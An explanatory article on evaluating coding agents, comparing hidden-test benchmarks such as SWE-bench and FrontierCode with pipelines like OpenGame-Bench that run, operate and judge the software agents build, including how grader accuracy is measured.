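# Evaluating coding agents by running the software they build: build health, usability and fit to the request

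## How a test suite and a running program give different evidence

A coding agent is a large language model working inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, write code and run commands, so that it can carry out a software task over many steps without human input between them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, points out that an agent's score always measures the model and harness together.

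People ask coding agents to repair or extend existing programs, or to build new ones from a description of a sentence or a page. The usual way to evaluate the result is to run a fixed set of automated tests on the agent's code and count how often it passes. During 2026, researchers published a series of evaluations that instead install and start the finished software, use it roughly as its future user would, check what appears on screen, and compare what happens with what the user asked for. These evaluations are execution-grounded, meaning that they judge the delivered software by what it does when it runs. They examine the artifact, which is the complete software with its code, assets (such as images and sounds) and configuration.

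### A passing test and a dead button

Suppose a user writes: "Make a web page where I can type a task, press Add and see it in a list. Let me tick tasks off when they're done." The agent writes the page and, for the logic behind it, a small function named `addTask`, which takes a list and some text and returns the list with the new task at the end. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one such part of a program with a known input and compares the output with a known right answer. Here are the function and a test for it, in JavaScript:

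```js
function addTask(list, text) {
  return [...list, { text: text, done: false }];
}

test("a new task goes on the list", () => {
  const result = addTask([], "Buy milk");
  expect(result).toEqual([{ text: "Buy milk", done: false }]);
});
```

The test passes, and it deserves to, because the function is correct. For the page to work, though, something must call `addTask` when the user presses the button, and here the agent slipped. On the page, the button has the identifier `add`. The line that should react to a click looks for `add-button`:

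```js
document.querySelector("#add-button")?.addEventListener("click", onAdd);
```

No such button exists. The `?.` makes the browser skip the rest of the line when the search finds nothing, so no error message appears either.

Anyone who opens the page finds the fault in a few seconds. When they type "Buy milk" and press Add, the words stay in the box and the list stays empty. They might also notice faults unrelated to `addTask`, such as having no way to tick off a task, or pale grey text on a white background.

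Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic ran into a larger version of the same fault in work published in March 2026. He had asked Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, to build a tool for making retro video games. The application looked about right when he opened it, but when he tried to play a game in it, his characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to input. The code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and the interface did not show where the break was.

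### From tests to a pass rate

A test suite is a collection of tests, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks that every agent attempts under the same rules. The best-known coding benchmark is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a change only if it resolved an issue (a filed bug report or feature request) and also touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

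For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the repair. It is not given the tests, which are therefore called a "hidden test suite". The benchmark's software then applies the model's edit and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human programmer's repair and passed afterwards. The second group, the regression tests, passed both before and after the repair, and checks that the edit hasn't broken existing behavior; the median task has 51 of these. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the test pass rate is the share of tasks resolved.

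In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks, the best result among the models Jimenez and colleagues tried. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing faulty tests and leaked solutions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

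Some newer benchmarks of this kind give partial credit instead of using all-or-nothing scoring. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) does this for 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for existing projects, mostly using checks that run the code. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed with 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

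### Where the check enters the program

All these benchmarks execute code. The unit test above, for example, runs `addTask`. Tests and the newer evaluations differ in where the check enters the program and how much of the program it covers.

A test author has to know a function's name, its inputs and the form of its output beforehand. In an existing Python project, many of these details are already settled because the functions exist and other code depends on them. But the agent wrote the to-do page from scratch. Another agent, or the same agent on another day, might have named the function `createItem` or written no separate function at all, and the test above would then fail even though the page works.

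A test can also drive the page from outside. A script that opens the page, types into the box, clicks the element with the identifier `add` and then counts the items in the list would catch the dead button. But the check is still fixed in advance, and it depends on the button's identifier. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) starts from the problem that, in applications generated by agents, the page structure, the labels and the route between screens may all differ between runs, so a script written for one version can break on the next.

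A test suite can still check things that a short session with the page would miss, such as whether `addTask` refuses an empty task and how it handles ten thousand tasks or two identical ones. The suite can run all these cases within moments and repeat them exactly for every agent. A person who adds "Buy milk", ticks it off and closes the page would learn none of this. Anthropic's guide lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of checks written as code. Among their weaknesses, it lists that they can fail valid solutions that take an unexpected form. Evaluating the to-do page requires both kinds of evidence, because the function can be correct even if the button doesn't work.

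### Five stages of a pipeline that runs the software

Evaluations that run the whole artifact differ a good deal in their details, but most of them go through the same stages:

1. Install and start: the pipeline installs the libraries that the artifact needs, builds it if it requires building, and launches it, usually at a local web address.
2. Operate: a script or a model clicks, types, scrolls or presses keys in the running program.
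3. Observe: the pipeline records what the program does in response, in screenshots, page contents and error messages.
4. Compare with the request: a grader sets this record against what the user asked for.
5. Score: the grader turns the comparison into numbers or labels.

Once a web application is running, the pipeline usually operates and observes it through a headless browser, which is a browser that another program runs without a visible window. It loads and draws pages like an ordinary browser, and it can click, type, and save screenshots and errors.

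It also gives access to the page's element tree, or DOM (document object model), which the browser builds when it loads the page. In the to-do page, the tree holds a text box, a button and a list, and each task would be a separate item under the list. A program can count those items before and after the click without a screenshot. With the dead button, the count is zero both times. *WebTestBench* (2026) forbids its testing agent to use screenshots; the agent must rely on the text, identifiers and similar attributes in the tree.

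The tree can also mislead, because a task in white letters on a white background is present in the DOM but invisible to the user. To catch this, a pipeline has to check the rendered image, which it can do with a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Speed and cost also affect the choice between the DOM and screenshots. According to Anthropic's guide, working through the DOM is faster but uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes and its operator pays for.

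A browser agent is a model that operates software through its interface by looking, clicking and typing. In *WebUIProof* (2026), the agent repeatedly observes changes in the DOM and on the screen, plans its next step, carries out an action such as a click or a drag, and checks whether the expected result has appeared. Such an agent doesn't need the to-do page's button to have the identifier `add`, because it can find the button by its visible label, "Add". But the agent's own mistakes are a new source of error. If it clicks beside the button, a working page looks broken, and *From Runnable to Shippable* warns that mistakes by off-the-shelf agents of this kind can confound the evaluation of the application.

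A judge is a model that reads evidence about an artifact and returns a score or verdict. One model can both operate the page and judge it, but some pipelines separate the two jobs. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) instructs its browser agent to report every action with its visible result, to state explicitly when nothing changed, and not to score the page. For the to-do page, the agent's report would contain a line such as "clicked Add, no visible change", which a judge could use as evidence. *WebCompass* (2026) discards any score that isn't supported by a screenshot, test result or error log.

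Judges often work from a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria that someone derives from the request. Two criteria for the to-do page are easy to derive: a typed task appears in the list when someone presses Add, and they can tick it off. Whoever writes the rubric must also decide whether to require that the text box clear after a task is added, since most people would expect this but the user never mentioned it.

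The scores cover up to three properties. Build health is whether the artifact installs, compiles, starts and runs without serious errors. Visual usability is whether the running software shows coherent content that a user can read and act on. Intent alignment is how far the software does what the user asked for. The to-do page has good build health, since it starts without an error message. A judge who saw only a screenshot might also give it a good mark for visual usability, because a button that does nothing looks the same as one that works. Its intent alignment is poor, since the main thing the user wanted never happens. Other pipelines combine everything into one verdict, like the evaluator in *WebGameBench* (2026), which labels each browser game excellent, usable or unusable.

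### Measuring the grader

A grader is any procedure that returns a verdict, whether a test suite, a judge or a person. Automated graders make mistakes, and the common way to find out how many is to have people check the same items. Imagine that a person and an automated grader each examine 100 features across a batch of to-do pages, and that the person's verdict counts as the truth. The counts here are invented:

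| | Person: works | Person: broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Grader rejects | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The 8 broken features that the grader accepted are false positives. The 4 working features that it rejected are false negatives.

Precision, the share of accepted features that work, is 90% (76 of 84). Recall, the share of working features that the grader accepted, is 95% (76 of 80). Raw agreement, the share of all features on which the grader and the person gave the same verdict, is 88% (76 plus 12, out of 100).

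These figures look comfortable, partly because most of the features work. A grader that accepted everything without looking would reach 80% raw agreement on this batch, with 80% precision and perfect recall. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of accepting and rejecting:

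κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the grader accepts 84% of features and the person accepts 80%, so by chance both would accept 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 of them and both would reject 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032. Chance agreement, p_e, is the sum of these, 0.704, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Kappa is 0 for the grader that accepts everything and 1 for perfect agreement.

Precision and recall also depend on which outcome counts as a positive. The figures above count working features as positives. If the purpose is to find defects, the same table gives a precision of 75% (12 of 16) and a recall of only 60% (12 of 20). The grader misses 8 of the 20 broken features, possibly including dead Add buttons, and this is hard to tell from the 88% agreement figure.

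Real evaluations show the same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. On 300 runs that people also judged, the browser evaluator in *EvoWeb* (2026) reached 87.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.72. The raw figure is almost the same as in the invented table, but kappa is clearly higher because chance agreement is lower, at about 56% (calculated from the two published figures) against 70% in the table. No single kappa threshold suits every evaluation, because kappa depends on the mix of working and broken features as well as on the grader's skill.

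## What test pass rates leave out

SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes grade patches (the sets of edits that agents submit) incorrectly. Several groups have compared the benchmark's results with fuller tests and with the judgments of experienced engineers and project maintainers. They found that the hidden tests passed some patches that were wrong or that maintainers didn't want, and rejected some that solved the problem.

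### Patches that pass and are wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, not the project's whole test suite. If a patch breaks something whose tests are in another file, it still counts as correct.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), measured how often this happens. The researchers took the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three coding agents and ran every test file in each project on them. A patch counted as broken if it failed a test that the human programmer's patch passed. The researchers repeated these tests 20 times to exclude any that fail at random, and ignored tests of formatting, such as stray spaces at the ends of lines.

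| Agent | Accepted patches | Broken under the full suite | Resolved, as reported | Resolved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of the broken patches, from CodeStory, dealt with an older format for session data in Django, a framework for building websites. It passed the tests in the changed files but failed a test in another file for the function that decodes this format, apparently because the patch's encoder no longer matched Django's decoder.

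Even a full suite covers only what the project's developers thought to test. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find differences in behavior that those tests miss. It gives a language model the agent's patch, the human patch and the surrounding code, and asks it for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference in behavior isn't necessarily a fault, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test the developers had written.

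CodeStory's patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, passed SWE-bench's tests for the issue even though the fix was wrong. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy had been rejecting ordinary points with an error that wrongly said they had imaginary coordinates. The human programmer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

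The other 51 of the 77 patches couldn't be judged right or wrong because the issues they addressed lacked detail. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to disk because of the canvas attached to them. Nobody had specified what should happen to the canvas. The agent's patch saved the figure without its canvas and left it without one on loading, while the human patch kept the canvas available.

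Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates resolved rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate counts no undecidable patches as wrong and assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among those that behave differently.

### Patches that pass and that maintainers would turn down

A project may also reject a patch that does what the issue asked. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR asked them whether they would merge each patch into the project's main version and, if not, for the main reason.

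The 296 patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. SWE-bench's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Reviewers differ in what they will accept, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%.

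After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. By a rough calculation from METR's averages, the adjusted gap would still exceed 15 points if the true figure were 55%.

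The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at their core task. Claude Opus 4 brought little further gain in mergeable patches, and many of its failures were now in code quality rather than in the tests. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

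The maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add, and this favored the agents. Other conditions favored the human programmers. The maintainers may have recognized some human patches from years before, and each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

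METR also found that merge rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. Nobody has yet repeated the review with models from late 2026, so it is unknown how far the gap has closed since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

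### Tests that reject working code

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out unfair tests and vague descriptions, but many flawed tasks remained. In February 2026, when OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the set, it published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

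In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types a programmer has declared. The test file imports a helper function by the name the original programmer gave it, `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails at the import, before any test checks the diagrams.

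In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems in one function, `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest in the same way. METR's study found a much lower rate of wrongful rejection. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and came from three projects, which didn't include pylint or SymPy, and because a patch can fail an unfair test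 and also be wrong.

When the answers are public, unfair tests also favor models that have seen them over equally good programmers who haven't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

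OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of these. They judged 249 tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. As before, some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements, but OpenAI also found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review's for 4.1%.

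The research group Epoch AI now labels the older set "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Leaderboard publishers could make such problems easier to see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include audit results, a list of the hidden requirements its tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

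### Why the same suite makes both errors

A programmer originally wrote each of the tests in these benchmarks to check one particular change, knowing what it contained and what the new functions were called. A test written for that purpose can safely import `get_annotation` by name, or leave out a case that the programmer's code obviously handles. These choices become a problem when a benchmark applies the same tests to thousands of solutions written by other people and models.

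Adding tests doesn't necessarily help, because a test that catches another wrong patch may also enforce a detail the request never stated. For the Matplotlib figure, a test that accessed the canvas after loading would separate the agent's patch from the human one, but the issue never mentioned that requirement. Two thirds of the patches that Wang and colleagues inspected were of this sort. In those cases, the request left out information about what the user wanted, and the remedy is to write a clearer request or ask the user.

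Other properties are hard to express as tests. A program can measure the distance between two buttons or the delay before a game character jumps, but somebody must first decide that the measurement matters and what value is acceptable. Few people would think to test whether a menu covers the text underneath it until they had seen it happen. Maintainability is even harder to test because it concerns how much work future changes to the code will take, which running the current version doesn't reveal.

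Tests are still useful for the things they do check. In *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, the newsletter writer pakodas points out that they are cheap and repeatable and leave no room for argument about whether a solution passed. By contrast, maintainers reviewing patches for METR rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged.

A failed test also shows exactly what went wrong. In the pylint task, the missing function's name appears in the log, so an auditor can see within a minute that the test is at fault. A reviewer's remark that a patch feels clumsy is much harder to check. Test suites can be improved, too. Wang and colleagues suggest adding PatchDiff's tests to the benchmark wherever they expose a real error, so that later patches with the same error fail automatically.

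Errors matter less for comparing agents if they affect all of them about equally. The three agents in the ICSE study lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points each and kept their order. According to pakodas, the study's error rates are large enough to shuffle leaderboard positions, and that could happen to agents within a point or so of each other. Absolute scores are less safe to rely on. METR warns against reading a 60% score as a 60% chance that an agent will resolve a real issue.

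### FrontierCode: tests with a maintainer's criteria

Newer test-based benchmarks try to reduce both kinds of error. DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, still relies on tests, but people wrote all 113 tasks from scratch so that no public solution exists. Its error rates, according to pakodas, are 0.3% for false positives and 1.1% for false negatives. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, departed further from the usual design with FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, a question METR had already asked.

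More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks for 36 projects that they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent also receives the project's general guidelines on tests and style. Hidden tests still decide whether the program behaves correctly, and ordinary commands check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. Lu and colleagues add four methods to these:

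- Adapted tests: where solutions may differ in names or wording, a language model edits the tests, or the code around them, to fit the agent's version before they run.
- Tests of the agent's tests: the grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the old, unrepaired code, where they must fail. A test that passes there hasn't captured the problem.
- Scope: the grader checks which files the agent changed and by how much, to catch unnecessary rewriting.
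- Code review: a language model reads the changes and scores them against a written criterion, such as following the project's conventions.

Adapting the tests would solve the `get_annotation` problem, since a model could rewrite the import to use the agent's name for the function. But a model that edits a test to fit the code might also stop the test from catching a real fault.

The maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. They wouldn't merge a change that fails a blocker, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

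One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line through the new function and the other lines directly. The output is identical to that of the preferred solution, so running the program would not reveal the problem. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

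Criteria like this depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them, and Cognition tries to test that judgement before using a task. The task's author first attempts to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria reject it. The author must also produce four solutions of different quality, to check that the scores separate them.

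Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, but they describe it once as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro and once as fewer false positives and false negatives. Outsiders can't easily determine which description is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, as pakodas points out. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, provides a partial check in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* by running its own version with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

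The best score on the 50 hardest of the original tasks was 13.4% in June 2026, by Claude Opus 4.8. It reached 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced these with tasks from more projects, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. Cognition published the following scores for both the previous version, 1.1, and the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026) | FrontierCode 1.1 | Points lost |
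|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These are average rubric scores, so they are not directly comparable with a test pass rate. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of Opus 5.5's solutions that cleared them all is at least 45.5% and probably higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports this pass rate separately. The gap between the best and worst models in the table also grew from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0.

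Part of the added difficulty comes from requirements that the prompt doesn't state. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, FrontierCode 2.0 requires the agent to find and fix both. This looks like the fault that OpenAI found in the `nthroot_mod` task, where the tests also covered problems the agent hadn't been told about. Cognition argues that an agent can infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code. OpenAI uses the same standard, and counts a missing requirement as a flaw only if the agent couldn't reasonably have inferred it. The maintainer decides what an agent could infer in a given task, and two maintainers might well disagree.

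The reference solutions needed correcting too. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the original programmer missed. Benchmarks that use the merged change as the reference solution include these mistakes.

FrontierCode covers much of what METR's maintainers objected to, including style, scope and damage to other code. Its graders run tests and commands and read the changes, but as Lu and colleagues describe them, none opens the finished program and uses it. This matters little for a library like SymPy, which has no graphical interface, but for a browser game, the graders would not check whether the player can see the character or whether the controls respond.

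## One pipeline from request to three scores: OpenGame-Bench

OpenGame-Bench evaluates coding agents by running the browser games they build, taking screenshots, and using a vision-language model to compare the result with the request. It gives each game separate scores for Build Health, Visual Usability and Intent Alignment. *OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced the benchmark alongside a coding agent for building browser games, also called OpenGame.

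### From a prompt to a valid run

The benchmark has 150 prompts in five genres: platformers (side-view games in which a character runs and jumps), top-down shooters, arcade classics, strategy games, and puzzle or interface games. The prompts come from public collections of game-jam entries (games made in short competitions) and from design briefs written with AI help. Jiang and colleagues checked by hand that each game can be built as a 2D web game. The agent receives only the prompt, with no starter code, and the benchmark has no reference version of the game to compare with the agent's.

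When the agent has finished, the pipeline builds the project if it needs building, serves its folder from a web server on the same machine, and opens the page in a headless browser. It can grade any folder with a working `index.html` file, whatever framework the agent used. A run is valid if it meets three conditions:

- The project builds, if it has a build step.
- The page loads from the local server without a fatal runtime error.
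- Automated play yields at least one screenshot that isn't empty.

Jiang and colleagues class all other runs as pipeline errors and exclude them from the published averages. They evaluate each task three times with different random seeds and report the mean. It isn't clear whether the agent builds three separate games or the pipeline grades one game three times. Only separate games would show how much an agent's work varies between attempts.

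The prompts for the competing systems contain one extra instruction, to use Phaser 3, a JavaScript framework for 2D games. Without it, models tend to write the whole game as a single file of plain JavaScript, and Jiang and colleagues wanted to compare how well agents organize a project with many files. As a result, the scores don't show the best browser game each model could make, and someone who asks for a game probably doesn't care which framework it uses.

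### What goes into each score

All three scores range from 0 to 100. Build Health reflects broken dependencies, JavaScript exceptions and files that silently fail to load. A project that can't build or crashes on loading never reaches this stage, so the score presumably separates games that run cleanly from those that run with faults, such as a missing image.

Visual Usability combines a program's measurements with a VLM judge's score. The program measures how varied the pixels in each frame are and whether anything moves.

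For Intent Alignment, the pipeline automatically turns the prompt into a list of requirements. A VLM judges whether the game satisfies each one, and the score is the weighted share satisfied.

Jiang and colleagues don't publish the formulas or weights for any of these scores. Their appendix contains the instructions for the OpenGame agent, including those for drawing sprites and composing music, but it doesn't include the judge's instructions or name the judge model.

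The weights can change a score a great deal. The project's own example request is a Snake clone with WASD controls and a dark theme. Suppose the list has three requirements: the WASD keys steer the snake, the snake grows when it eats, and the theme is dark. With equal weights, a game that fails only on theme and one that fails only on steering both score 67. If steering counts for 5, growth for 4 and theme for 1, the first scores 90 and the second 50. These weights are invented, but readers of the published results can't tell which scheme is closer to the real one. By contrast, *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publishes its category weights: 0.35 each for content depth and for art and presentation, and 0.15 each for core mechanics and functional visuals.

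It is also unclear whether a partly satisfied requirement earns partial credit. OpenGame's best intent score is 65.1, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the missing 34.9 points as the share of weighted requirements left "partially or fully unsatisfied". If partly satisfied requirements earn some credit, that share must be larger than 34.9%.

### What three numbers show that one would hide

Jiang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The table shows eight of them, with scores from April 2026. Cursor is a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, and qwen-code is an open-source coding agent. Jiang and colleagues trained the GameCoder-27B model for game programming.

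| System | Build Health | Visual Usability | Intent Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGame with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| qwen-code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| OpenGame with GameCoder-27B | 63.9 | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 58.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 57.4 | 52.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 53.6 | 60.2 | 42.1 |
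| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 57.0 | 38.9 | 33.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's games scored almost as well on visuals as those Cursor built with Claude, but they satisfied far fewer of the requirements. DeepSeek V3.2's games ran with fewer faults than Gemini's but scored 21 points lower on visuals. A simple average of the three scores would be 52.0 for Gemini and 43.1 for DeepSeek, which would hide DeepSeek's lead on Build Health. Gemini's average would also be close to GPT-5.1's 53.2, although Gemini scored about 7 points higher on visuals and 7 points lower on intent.

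The harness also affects scores a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.3 on intent when it wrote the game in one go and 65.1 inside OpenGame, which plans the game, starts from a template, and then builds, tests and repairs the project. Without repair rounds, OpenGame's Build Health was only 58.4, and most of the improvement from adding them came in the first three.

Jiang and colleagues don't report standard errors, so small differences in their results are hard to interpret. For example, the last stage of GameCoder-27B's training raised its Build Health by 0.4 points, which could easily be noise.

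Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), in which agents also start from an empty folder and build games from 97 briefs, reports an overall score of 79.7 for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, nearly 18 points above Claude Opus 4.7. Its tasks and scoring differ, so the 79.7 isn't comparable with any figure in the table, but the gap between the two models suggests that the April scores went out of date quickly.

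### Why puzzle games score lower

OpenGame's intent score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 varies widely by genre. It is 76.8 for platformers, 71.4 for top-down shooters, 66.5 for arcade classics, 58.2 for strategy games and 52.6 for puzzle and interface games. Cursor also scores lower in the last two genres.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to errors that give the agent nothing to react to during debugging. If a platformer's collision code is wrong, the character falls through the floor. But much of a puzzle game's logic, such as tracking which items the player holds or deciding whether three matching tiles should disappear, is only loosely tied to what the program draws. When that logic is wrong, the compiler gives no warning and the game doesn't crash.

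This plausibly explains why the agent builds worse puzzle games, but the same lack of visible evidence also affects the judge. One of OpenGame's demonstration prompts asks for a card game in which players cast spells by answering trivia questions, with extra damage for several correct answers in a row. To check this, the judge has to answer a few questions correctly and compare the damage before and after. If it never gets that far, a judge that rejects whatever it can't confirm will mark down a working game, and a lenient judge will pass a broken one. Jiang and colleagues don't state which instruction their judge follows.

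The genres ranked differently under another grader. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenGame with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 prompts of their own, using a GPT-5.5 judge that plays each game with mouse and keyboard. OpenGame passed 59.7% of the criteria for puzzle games, 55.1% for platformers and 50.3% for shooters. This judge has the opposite weakness, because agents that play through the screen are slow and often mistime jumps, which can make a working platformer look broken. Although the prompts also differ, the reversal makes it risky to conclude from OpenGame-Bench that agents are worse at building puzzle games, since part of the gap may come from what each grader can check.

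### Does the pipeline play the games?

Luo and colleagues object that OpenGame-Bench "does not judge games through gameplay interactions". In their view, many serious faults, such as unresponsive controls or unreachable goals, appear only when somebody plays. In their benchmark, the agent must submit recorded inputs with its game, and the grader replays them and judges the resulting video.

Jiang and colleagues do mention play in their condition for a valid run, which refers to screenshots taken "during automated play". In the README that accompanied OpenGame's code in late April 2026, they add that the benchmark drives games with "scripted interactions" and checks the controls, the progress of the game, and winning and losing. Scripted input is an acceptable form of interaction under Luo and colleagues' own definition.

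However, the paper doesn't specify which keys the script presses, for how long, or whether the script is adapted to each game. Nor does it specify whether the judge of Intent Alignment sees what happened before and after each key press or only a set of screenshots. Both accounts could be partly right if the pipeline presses some keys to start the game and the judge then looks at still pictures. In that case, the judge could easily pass a game that looks right but ignores all input, as Rajasekaran's did.

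The kind of script would also affect the genres differently. Pressing the arrow keys and space bar at random will usually make a platformer character run and jump, but it is unlikely to swap two particular tiles in a matching game, let alone finish a level.

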